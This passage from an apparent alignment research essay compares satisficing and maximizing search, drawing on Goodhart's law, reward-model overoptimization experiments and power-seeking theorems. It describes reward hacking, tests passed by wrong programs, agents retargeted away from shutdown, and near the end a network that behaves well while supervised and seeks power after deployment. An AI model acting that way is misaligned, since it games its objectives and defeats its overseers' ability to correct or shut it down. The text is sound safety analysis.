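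But the search stops at the simple strategy only if that strategy meets the threshold. Suppose the network moves to a harder setting, where the simple strategy scores 65 and the complicated one still scores 95. The search with the threshold of 75 now rejects the simple strategy and continues until it reaches the complicated one. The drop in the simple strategy's score changes what the search does, even though its objective, threshold and generator stay the same.

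Shinriki and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a defining feature of satisficing. In their account, a satisficing agent, unlike a maximizing one, changes its behavior depending on whether it has reached the acceptable range. Their agents, for example, kept exploring when the aspiration level was out of reach. A trained network's good behavior on test tasks where it easily reaches its threshold is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave on tasks where it can't.

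The threshold might also move. Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find. If a network learned to adjust its threshold like this, a run of easy tasks could raise it from 75 to above 80, so the simple strategy would no longer be good enough. Easy tasks could then lead to the complicated strategy, just as hard ones could.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish suboptimality alignment from the case of a network that has the right objective but makes mistakes. Better reasoning reduces that network's mistakes, but it can remove the limitation that made a suboptimality-aligned network behave well.

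### Which way training moves the threshold

We might expect training to favor high thresholds, since it selects networks that score well. To test this with the earlier delivery van example, suppose a network searches the ten routes in their original order, and training rewards it for the score of the route it returns, minus a penalty for each route it evaluates.

| Threshold | Route taken | Score | Routes evaluated | Reward, charge of 1 | Reward, charge of 5 | Reward, charge of 10 |
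|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 58 | 2 | 56 | 48 | 38 |
| 70 | 4 | 72 | 4 | 68 | 52 | 32 |
| 80 | 7 | 88 | 7 | 81 | 53 | 18 |
| 90 | 9 | 94 | 9 | 85 | 49 | 4 |

With a charge of 1 per evaluation, the highest of these thresholds earns the most. With a charge of 5, the best threshold is 80, and with a charge of 10 it is 50. Pressure for higher scores favors a higher threshold, while pressure for less computation favors a lower one, and the balance depends on the size of the charge.

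Stopping a search early often saves no computation, because a standard network runs all its layers on every input, even if it finds a good option halfway through. Training is then unlikely to favor stopping early, unless the unused layers can do something else that improves the score. The number of layers still limits the search. Hubinger and colleagues note that this limit loosens if a network can store intermediate results and return to them later, since it can then spread a long computation over many steps.

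Scores can also improve without a change in the threshold. If training taught the van's generator to propose route 9 first, the network would score 94 after evaluating only one route. Training that penalizes computation especially favors this kind of improvement. The resulting network searches very little and depends almost entirely on what its generator has learned to propose.

The shape of the base objective also matters. If a network earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, it gains nothing from finding a better way to reach the door. Training would raise the threshold only until the network reliably reached doors.

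All this assumes that the network's own scores agree with the reward. Training raises performance on the base objective, but a higher threshold on the mesa-objective may lower that performance. Suppose the complicated strategy in the earlier example scores 95 on the mesa-objective but earns a reward of only 10, while the simple one earns 90. If the network finds the complicated strategy during training, gradient descent could restore the reward to 90 by correcting the mesa-objective, lowering the threshold, or making the search too weak to find that strategy. The last two changes leave the wrong objective in place. Training could therefore produce a satisficing search that behaves well only because it stops early.

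Developers could penalize computation to keep learned searches short. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because it favors working out useful rules during training over leaving that work to a search. But they call such a penalty a "double-edged sword" because it also favors objectives that take little computation to pursue over accurate ones. In their example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduced its chances of reproducing twenty years later before it saw any reason to avoid doing so, which takes far more thought than simply disliking pain.

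Suppose, for example, that the penalty is 5 points for evaluating an option accurately and 1 point for evaluating it by a rough proxy. A network that evaluates four options accurately and scores 72 has 52 left. One that evaluates four by the proxy and scores only 65 has 61 left, so training selects it. Without the penalty, training would have selected the accurate network. The penalty has shortened the search but also led training to select a worse objective.

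Hubinger and colleagues offered these as hypotheses and did not test them experimentally. They don't discuss thresholds separately from other limits on search, so the conclusions about thresholds are extrapolations from their reasoning. On that reasoning, training doesn't naturally produce either a high or a low threshold. A low one is most likely where searching takes a lot of computation or where further search would lower the reward. In the second case, the network may be stopping early because its objective is wrong.

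## How far each kind of search exploits a flawed objective

When a search uses a flawed objective, stopping early helps only if accurately scored options can reach the threshold. If they often do, a satisficing search usually finds one of them first. If they almost never do, it keeps rejecting options until it finds one that the objective badly overrates, which is also where a long maximizing search tends to end.

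### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A threshold helps more with some of these than with others.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the true goal plus random noise, so high-scoring options tend to turn out worse than their scores. Any inexact measure has this problem. A threshold reduces the disappointment, because luck contributes less to a moderate score, but the options it accepts are also worse on average. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest variant to deal with, since one can use Bayes' rule to mark down high scores according to how noisy they are.

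Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches options for which the measure no longer relates to the goal in the usual way. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for. Or the measure may have been too simple all along, like a straight line that fits a curve well over the observed range but badly outside it. A threshold helps most in these cases because, if ordinary options can reach it, the search stops among options for which the measure still works.

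In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without teaching the students anything. A low threshold doesn't prevent this, because changing a grade to 60 is as easy as changing it to 100. The threshold helps here only if teaching is enough to reach 60 and the search considers teaching before altering grades. A threshold can also help when the damage grows with the size of the intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who relies on a model of wind speeds but builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. A planner with a modest target would build fewer windmills and slow the wind less.

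Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. In the standard (and possibly untrue) story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Whether a threshold helps depends on how well cheats can score. Suppose a buyer receives honest bids that score between 60 and 90. If a cheat can score 95, a buyer who takes the highest bid always picks the cheat, while one who takes the first bid above 70 may come to an honest one first. If cheats can score only 75, the buyer who takes the highest bid avoids them as long as some honest bid scores higher, but the buyer with the threshold might still pick a cheat. Cheats who know the threshold can also tailor their bids to meet it.

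Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. The causal variant requires an intervention and the adversarial variant a second agent, so both are harder to capture in a simple calculation.

### When the errors are random noise

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This example and the later one with a rare exploit are invented for illustration.

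Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this situation. When both averages are 0,

expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error).

Both variances are 1 here, so half of any score is luck on average. A candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

The table compares a satisficing search, which accepts the first candidate whose score is in some top fraction of all possible scores, with a maximizing search, which picks the highest-scoring of a fixed number of candidates. In each row, the two searches examine the same number of candidates on average.

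| Satisficing rule | Average true value | Maximizing rule | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in the top half | 0.56 | Best of 2 | 0.40 |
| First in the top 10% | 1.24 | Best of 10 | 1.09 |
| First in the top 1% | 1.88 | Best of 100 | 1.77 |
| First in the top 0.1% | 2.38 | Best of 1,000 | 2.29 |

A search with a demanding threshold therefore selects about as hard as one that maximizes over a modest sample. It even does slightly better, because a fixed batch of 100 contains no candidate from the top 1% about 37% of the time, and sometimes contains several when the search can use only one.

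In this example, raising the threshold widens the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value, but the true value rises too, so more selection is never harmful even though the score is flawed. A search that stops early ends with a smaller gap but a worse option.

### When a few candidates are exploits

The outcome is very different if the errors are rare and large. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, which the evaluator scores at 10 although its true value is −100. The evaluator scores the other candidates correctly, and their values follow the same normal distribution as before.

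If a search takes the first candidate to reach the threshold, the chance that it takes an exploit is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × share of honest candidates that pass).

About 16% of honest candidates reach a threshold of 1, so the chance that a passing candidate is an exploit is roughly 0.001/0.16, or 0.6%. Just 0.13% of honest candidates reach a threshold of 3, so those that pass are only slightly more common than exploits.

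| Search | Candidates examined (average) | Chance of an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| Threshold 1 | 6 | 0.6% | 0.89 |
| Threshold 2 | 42 | 4.2% | −1.9 |
| Threshold 3 | 426 | 43% | −41 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.53 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 9.5% | −7.3 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | −62 |

Searches do well when they examine few candidates, whether they maximize or satisfice. A maximizing search over 426 candidates returns an exploit 35% of the time, somewhat less often than the satisficing search that examines 426 on average. This fits the quantilizer bound, which limits expected harm based on the number of candidates the search draws.

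With a fixed generator, though, extra computation adds optimization pressure to a maximizing search, while the pressure from a threshold depends only on the share of candidates that pass it. If the maximizing search can check 10,000 candidates instead of 10, it is almost certain to return an exploit. A satisficing search with a threshold of 1 still stops after about six candidates, and its risk of returning an exploit stays at 0.6%.

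This protection disappears if honest candidates almost never reach the threshold. At a threshold of 5, fewer than one honest candidate in a million passes, so the search almost always continues until it finds an exploit or runs out of time. It finds an exploit 9.5% of the time if it has time for 100 candidates and 63% of the time if it has time for 1,000, the same as the maximizing search.

How high the threshold is therefore matters less than how it compares with what honest candidates can achieve. If a better generator raised every honest candidate's value by 2, a threshold of 3 would be as safe as a threshold of 1 was before. If the task became harder and every honest candidate's value fell by 2, the search with a threshold of 1 would return an exploit 43% of the time.

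### How common large errors are

In part of *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider selection that keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold t, and study what happens as t keeps rising. They note that this kind of selection could model "a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions".

The outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options eventually falls back to the average for all options. A very high threshold is then no better than choosing at random,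 because nearly all the options that pass do so through a large error, and their true value is otherwise ordinary.

The earlier example behaves similarly if the exploits are worth 0 instead of −100. The average true value is 1.52 at a threshold of 1 and rises to 2.27 at a threshold of 2. It then drops to 1.89 at 3 and to 0.13 at 4.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a related conclusion. In their model, normally distributed errors have only a weak Goodhart effect. But if the errors follow a power law, a kind of heavy-tailed distribution, with a thicker tail than the goal's, then the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there tends to indicate a worse option. They suggest that this could affect almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment it operates in, and that tests beforehand may miss it.

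Light-tailed errors do much less harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value of accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error is independent of the true value, the error's tail thins out fast enough, and true values have no upper limit. This happened with random noise.

It matters a great deal whether the errors are independent of the true values. In their counterexample, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator correctly scores options whose true values lie outside the range −1 to 1, but its scores for ordinary options, those within the range, contain a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Although the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, almost everything that passes a threshold of 6 is worth at most 1. This is because only about one option in a billion is really worth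 6 or more, while roughly one in a thousand is an ordinary option with an error large enough to pass. Raising the threshold further doesn't help.

### Experiments with reward models

Researchers have measured these effects with selection rules that engineers designed, such as taking the highest-scoring of several answers. The experiments do not examine searches that a network learned to run internally. Their results are evidence about learned search only to the extent that its generator and evaluator behave like those in the experiments.

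Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the main early experiment. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then select or train for answers it scores highly. Measuring how far this can go before quality declines requires many human judgments, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked how the gold model scored them.

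"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested best-of-n sampling, which picks the answer with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to earn higher proxy scores. With both methods, the average gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

They measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's usual one. For a satisficing search with independent draws and a pass rate of q, this equals log(1/q), which is the optimization pressure in different units. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n closely followed

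d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy model. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values), the curve looks like this:

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

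In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. attribute part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, the effect of noise in the proxy, which reduces α. But noise alone would never make the gold score fall. They think extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible for the decline and for the β term, since strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy learned from. In another experiment, for example, models produced very long answers where short ones would have been better. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

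One of their sample questions is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. A satisficing search with a threshold of 0.2 would have accepted the sponge, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected it. But single questions don't follow the average curve closely. With n = 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and its gold score was higher than even the sponge's. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, but the gold model was only a stand-in for human judgment.

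A threshold at the right level would stop the search near the peak of the curve. Developers can't find that level from the proxy's scores alone, because those keep rising past the peak. They need an independent measure of true quality, such as the gold model. In the reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on gold scores as stopping training earlier, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model.

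*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this experiment its closest empirical predecessor and notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall with a training method that uses no separate reward model.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in real reward models. Errors are hard to observe, so they examined the scores, which would usually be heavy-tailed if the errors were. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would overrate and found none with very high scores, but they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

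These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent. The features that lead a reward model to overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, while the open ones don't. If the errors aren't independent, light-tailed reward-model scores aren't enough to show that a high threshold is safe.

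### Stopping before the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward in ten proportions, which gave proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The fall was less severe when they trained myopic agents, which give less weight to later rewards.

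Their explanation is geometric. A person who wants to go north but follows a compass that points 60 degrees east of north still moves half a step north with each step. Eventually she hits a wall and has to slide along it in whichever direction best matches the compass. If the wall turns her another 50 degrees away from north, she is heading 110 degrees from north, so she still makes progress by the compass but moves away from her goal. The limits on what an agent can do act like such walls.

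The researchers derived a stopping rule from this. The agent has to know the greatest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. It stops when its progress on the proxy, relative to how much its behavior changes, falls below a limit proportional to sin θ. In the example, sin 60° is about 0.87, and sliding along the wall gives cos 50°, or about 0.64, of a full step of progress by the compass, so she stops at the wall.

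The rule is deliberately pessimistic. If the wall had turned her 50 degrees toward north instead, she would have been heading almost straight for her goal. But she can't tell whether north is to the left or right of her compass direction, so she would stop there too. In every experimental case, the rule prevented the true reward from falling, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the assumed angle is too small, the rule may provide no protection.

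Under this rule, the agent stops early when further gains become too small for the risk, much as Stigler's buyer stops when another look is no longer worth the cost. This isn't quite satisficing in Simon's sense, because the agent has no score that it considers good enough. The rule limits the training process, so it wouldn't necessarily limit a search that the trained network runs afterward.

### Selecting answers from a language model

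More recent research focuses on selection after training, when a model produces several answers and a separate rule chooses among them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a peak followed by a decline, and stopping before the decline again requires knowing where the peak is.

A better evaluator also helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. The paper instead proposes adding pessimism when selecting answers, which doesn't require retraining the reward model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that no selection method can fully compensate for a poor reward model. If the model's scores contain little information about true quality, ranking the answers or applying a threshold can't add that information.

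Some methods use thresholds mainly to save computation. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each new answer as a box that takes computation to open and contains an unknown reward. The algorithm uses the answers so far to learn when another is no longer worth the computation. On two standard datasets, it matched the performance of best-of-n sampling with 15% to 35% fewer answers on average. There is little reason to expect this saving to make the search safer, because a threshold chosen to achieve the same scores as best-of-n has to select about as strongly.

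*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to Simon's idea. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one criterion, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected scores on others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. In a preliminary test, a language model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, which suggested that raising the score much further would gain little.

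The researchers then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model. On helpfulness, SITAlign won or tied against the baseline 22.3% more often than the other method did, and it still met its harmlessness threshold. The other method did better on harmlessness. When the researchers raised SITAlign's threshold, helpfulness declined and the gains in harmlessness leveled off.

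This is evidence that a threshold can be enough for some criteria, but it is weak evidence about exploitation, because SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness and so could exploit flaws in the helpfulness reward model. GPT-4 also helped set the threshold and then judged the results, so its mistakes could affect both. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

The clearest test of stopping at the first acceptable answer comes from computer programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied language models that keep writing programs until one passes a set of automatic tests. Some incorrect programs pass because the tests don't check everything. More attempts don't make an incorrect program less likely to pass, so these false positives limit the accuracy of the accepted programs no matter how much computation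 is available.

Suppose 20% of a weak model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. Of the programs that pass, 20 in 25 are correct, so accepted programs are correct 80% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. A stronger model whose first attempt is correct 90% of the time will always do better. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models also tend to produce more false positives on two standard sets of programming problems whose tests have limited coverage. They concluded that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match the first attempts of a sufficiently strong one.

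They also found that the best number of attempts was often fewer than 10 once they counted the harm from accepting wrong programs. The example with exploits helps explain why. Suppose a model can't solve a particular problem, but 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Its chance of submitting a wrong program is 5% with one attempt, 40% with up to ten and over 99% with up to a hundred. On a problem like this, extra computation makes even a satisficing search more likely to return a wrong program. Limiting the number of attempts helps because the search can then end without submitting anything.

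## Whether good-enough search leads to power-seeking

Satisficing agents can tend to seek power even when their goals seem to require little of it, such as making only a hundred paperclips. Alexander Turner showed that satisficers, as he defines them, tend to keep their options open, like maximizers, because there are more ways to choose from a large set of outcomes than from a small one. But his definition assumes that the agent chooses among acceptable options without favoring any of them. A search that looks at options in a fixed order may have a much weaker or much stronger tendency to seek power.

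### Copies of a smaller set

In Turner's example, a robot chooses among a cherry, an apple and a banana. The cherry is to its left, the other two are to its right, and it can't turn back. Going right is a very mild case of power-seeking, because it leaves the robot with two possible outcomes instead of one.

If the robot gives the cherry a utility of 3, the apple 2 and the banana 1, a maximizer goes left. If we swap the utilities of the cherry and the apple, the apple is worth 3 and the maximizer goes right. It also goes right if we instead swap those of the cherry and the banana. So for every utility function that sends a maximizer left, there are two variants that send it right. In Turner's terms, the set on the right contains two copies of the set on the left, because relabeling the cherry as either of the other fruits turns the left set into part of the right one.

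An orbit consists of all the utility functions that result from assigning the same utilities in different orders. Here the orbit has six members, and the cherry has the highest utility in two of them. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli generalized this count in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose n different swaps each redirect a decision rule from the small set to the large one, and no two of them produce the same variant. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many members favor the large set as favor the small one.

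The ratio can be enormous when one option is shutdown, because an agent that shuts down can bring about only one outcome, while one that stays on might bring about millions. If the larger set contains a million copies of the smaller one, then for each utility function that favors shutdown, at least a million variants favor avoiding it.

### Why the argument covers satisficers

Turner's satisficer considers every outcome it could bring about, discards those whose expected utility is below a threshold, and picks one of the rest uniformly at random. His proof uses only two facts about how this agent chooses. The first is that its choice doesn't depend on how the outcomes are labeled, so if the cherry and the apple swap utilities, the robot's chances of picking them swap too. The second is that it is at least as likely to pick an outcome from a set as from any part of that set. For example, the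 robot's chance of picking the apple or the banana can't be lower than its chance of picking the apple.

Suppose that under some utility function the robot is more likely to go left than right. If we swap the utilities of the cherry and the apple, the robot becomes as likely to pick the apple as it was to pick the cherry. Its chance of going right is at least that high, so it is now more likely to go right than left. Swapping the cherry with the banana has the same effect. So again, every utility function that makes the robot more likely to go left has two variants that make it more likely to go right. The proof doesn't require the robot to pick the best fruit.

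The argument therefore covers a wide range of agents. Turner's list includes:

- agents that maximize expected utility, and agents that minimize it
- Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose an option with a probability that grows exponentially with its expected utility
- agents that draw some options uniformly at random and take the best of them
- satisficers, as he defines them
- quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution.

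Turner and Tadepalli prove that agents tend to seek power under any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. The theorem covers an agent that accepts only plans with an expected utility of exactly 1, so aiming at a target doesn't by itself prevent power-seeking. The SatisfIA designs could avoid it, because they choose among the plans that hit the target by criteria other than expected utility.

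These rules are all retargetable. The parameter that redirects the choice doesn't have to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli describe a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the smaller set only if the number is 1, so it picks the larger set for the other five. Their example of a rule that isn't retargetable is a "stubborn" one that picks the smaller set whatever its parameters are.

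### The order in which a search looks

Simon's kind of search is somewhere between the even-handed satisficer and the stubborn rule. The following comparison uses Turner's three fruits but is not his. The fruits have utilities 3, 2 and 1, assigned in each of the six possible orders, and the threshold is 2. One satisficing search checks the cherry, then the apple, then the banana, while another checks the apple, then the banana, then the cherry.

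| Cherry | Apple | Banana | Maximizer | Turner's satisficer | Search, cherry first | Search, cherry last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | cherry | cherry or apple | cherry | apple |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | cherry | cherry or banana | cherry | banana |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | apple | cherry or apple | cherry | apple |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | banana | cherry or banana | cherry | banana |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | apple | apple or banana | apple | apple |
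| 1 | 2 | 3 | banana | apple or banana | apple | apple |

The maximizer picks the cherry in two of the six cases. Turner's satisficer picks it half the time in four cases and never in the other two, so both pick it with an average probability of 1/3. The search that checks the cherry first picks it in four cases, and the search that checks it last never picks it.

Turner's proof fails for the third agent because its choice depends on the options' labels. If the cherry and the apple swap utilities in the first row, the cherry is still worth 2. The search still picks it because it passes the test and comes first.

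A search that checked the cherry second would pick it in two cases out of six. The probability averaged over all search orders is again 1/3. Turner's satisficer is therefore equivalent to a satisficing search whose generator proposes outcomes in random order.

The threshold determines how much the order matters. The next table gives the number of cases, out of six, in which each agent picks the cherry.

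| Threshold | Turner's satisficer (average) | Search, cherry first | Search, cherry last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 3, only the best fruit passes, so every agent behaves like a maximizer, while a threshold of 1 lets every fruit pass, so the search takes whatever the generator proposes first. Lowering the threshold doesn't change how often Turner's satisficer keeps its options open, but it makes the result of an ordered search depend more on the generator and less on the utility function. A low threshold makes power-seeking rarer than the theorem would suggest if a network's generator proposes modest plans first, and more common if training has taught the generator to start by gathering resources because that usually helped.

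Turner pointed out that his theorems don't always apply to biased decision procedures, and he gave imitation learning as an example. A network that learns to copy people's actions is biased toward the kind of behavior in its examples, and supplying a different utility function is not enough to redirect it. He thought such a network was much less likely to do anything catastrophic. It is also less flexible, since it is hard to get an imitator to do a backflip if the person it imitates can't do one.

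A quantilizer with a human base distribution gets its safety from a similar bias. A satisficing search whose generator has learned from human behavior might be safe for the same reason, but only while the kinds of plans people make can reach the threshold. If they can't, the generator continues until it reaches plans that people would rarely make.

### Choosing actions and choosing outcomes

An agent that acts at random doesn't gain power. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who presses buttons at random soon runs into a ghost. The counting argument may seem to imply the opposite, because if most options involve gaining power, an agent that chose among them at random should gain it.

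Turner answers that choosing a random action is very different from choosing a random outcome and then working out how to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Most destinations require the driver to stay on the road. Similarly, most of the ways a game of Pac-Man could end require the player to survive the first level.

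They work through a larger case with the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts on a platform and has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four lead to death. A rule that is even-handed among the five actions will tend to pick one of those four and die. Now suppose the rule is instead even-handed among everything that could be on the screen after 1,000 steps. This rule will tend to climb down and leave the room, because far more of those screens lie outside the first room, where there are more rooms, scores and combinations of items.

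A trained agent can follow the second pattern only if its training could discover what lies outside. Turner and Tadepalli argue that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room when its reward depended only on the items it ended up with, so changing the rewards couldn't make it leave. But suppose an algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, which contain a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room with a key, the key must have a higher reward than the sword. Swapping the two rewards then produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be even more retargetable.

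This part of the paper is semi-formal reasoning about algorithms, and Turner and Tadepalli didn't train agents to test it. In 2022 they thought reinforcement learning agents were harmless in this respect because they couldn't learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes. On that view, this safety would disappear as training improved.

The distinction also applies to learned search, because a generator can propose either actions or outcomes. One network might try a short sequence of familiar actions and check whether the result is good enough. Another might propose a result and then work out the steps to produce it. Even if both have the same objective and threshold, the second is much closer to the agents in Turner's theorems.

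### Objectives that training is likely to produce

In these theorems, "most" refers to the members of an orbit, the set of objectives produced by shuffling utilities among outcomes, but developers don't choose objectives that way. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent. He writes that choosing a good reward function may be hard, but that this claim needs a separate argument.

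*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a later version of his critique, illustrates the problem using the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. The person values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffled the four values among the options, a crime would get the highest value three times in four. Adding more crimes would raise that share. But it would be odd to conclude that the person is lucky to be helpful, because nothing about how he acquired his values made the shuffled versions likely.

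Thorstad also questions how the theorems count outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most objectives favor going there. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as more or less one outcome, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

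Duplicate outcomes can change a satisficer's behavior even when they don't change a maximizer's. Suppose there are ten identical cherries on the left, and the robot values them equally. Across the six ways to shuffle the utilities of the three kinds of fruit, a maximizer still goes left in two. With a threshold of 2, Turner's satisficer goes left with a probability of 10/11 in the four cases where cherries are acceptable, or about 61% on average, up from 33% with a single cherry. The probability rises because the satisficer picks at random among acceptable outcomes, and the extra cherries add more of them on the left. The number of ways to do something can therefore affect a satisficing search in practice, provided the generator is more likely to propose things that can happen in many ways.

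Turner has reservations too. He and Tadepalli note in their paper that a trained network doesn't necessarily pursue reward. Turner later said that his first paper on power-seeking had "super strongly" made the mistake of assuming that it does, and he came to see the focus on optimal policies as a red herring for alignment. He still thought the newer theorems were informative about agents that make decisions based on some quantity, such as the number of diamonds that would result.

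Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) is the reply to Thorstad that takes training most seriously. They consider a trained agent that can choose to shut down in a situation it never met in training. They show that the agent can be retargeted away from shutdown without changing any of the rewards it received in training. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to is enough. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once but the reward for the other state repeatedly, so the swap works if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards.

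Suppose that shutting down is worth 20 and the other state is worth 1 per step, with each step counting for 90% as much as the one before. Staying on is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so a maximizer shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and the other state is worth 20 per step, which makes staying on worth 200, so a maximizer stays on. If neither state came up in training, both objectives would have earned the same training score, as in the maze with red doors.

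This answers part of the objection, because it limits the count to objectives that fit the training data, but it doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce each of them. The result also depends on the objective controlling the choice. Suppose a satisficing search always considers shutdown first. With a threshold of 15, it shuts down before the swap and stays on after it, like the maximizer. With a threshold of 1, it shuts down both before and after the swap.

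Another reason Thorstad is optimistic about training is that language models understand human morality fairly well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but much weaker evidence about which plans would pass an internal test in a network pursuing a goal over many steps.

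*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could reward the wrong goals even in a network that understands what people want. If a network with a misaligned goal predicts that its supervisors would penalize it for seeking power, it behaves well and earns high reward, which reinforces that goal. After deployment, it could seek power more directly. The argument assumes goals with a broad scope, which a network can have whether or not it maximizes. A satisficing network could follow the same path if only supervision kept power-seeking plans below its threshold for an acceptable plan.

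### Which kinds of power random goals favor

Two philosophers have examined the counting argument without relying on reinforcement learning. One of them, Gallow, asks in *Instrumental Divergence* what an instrumentally rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He finds three biases: toward choices that leave less to chance, toward preserving its current desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later.

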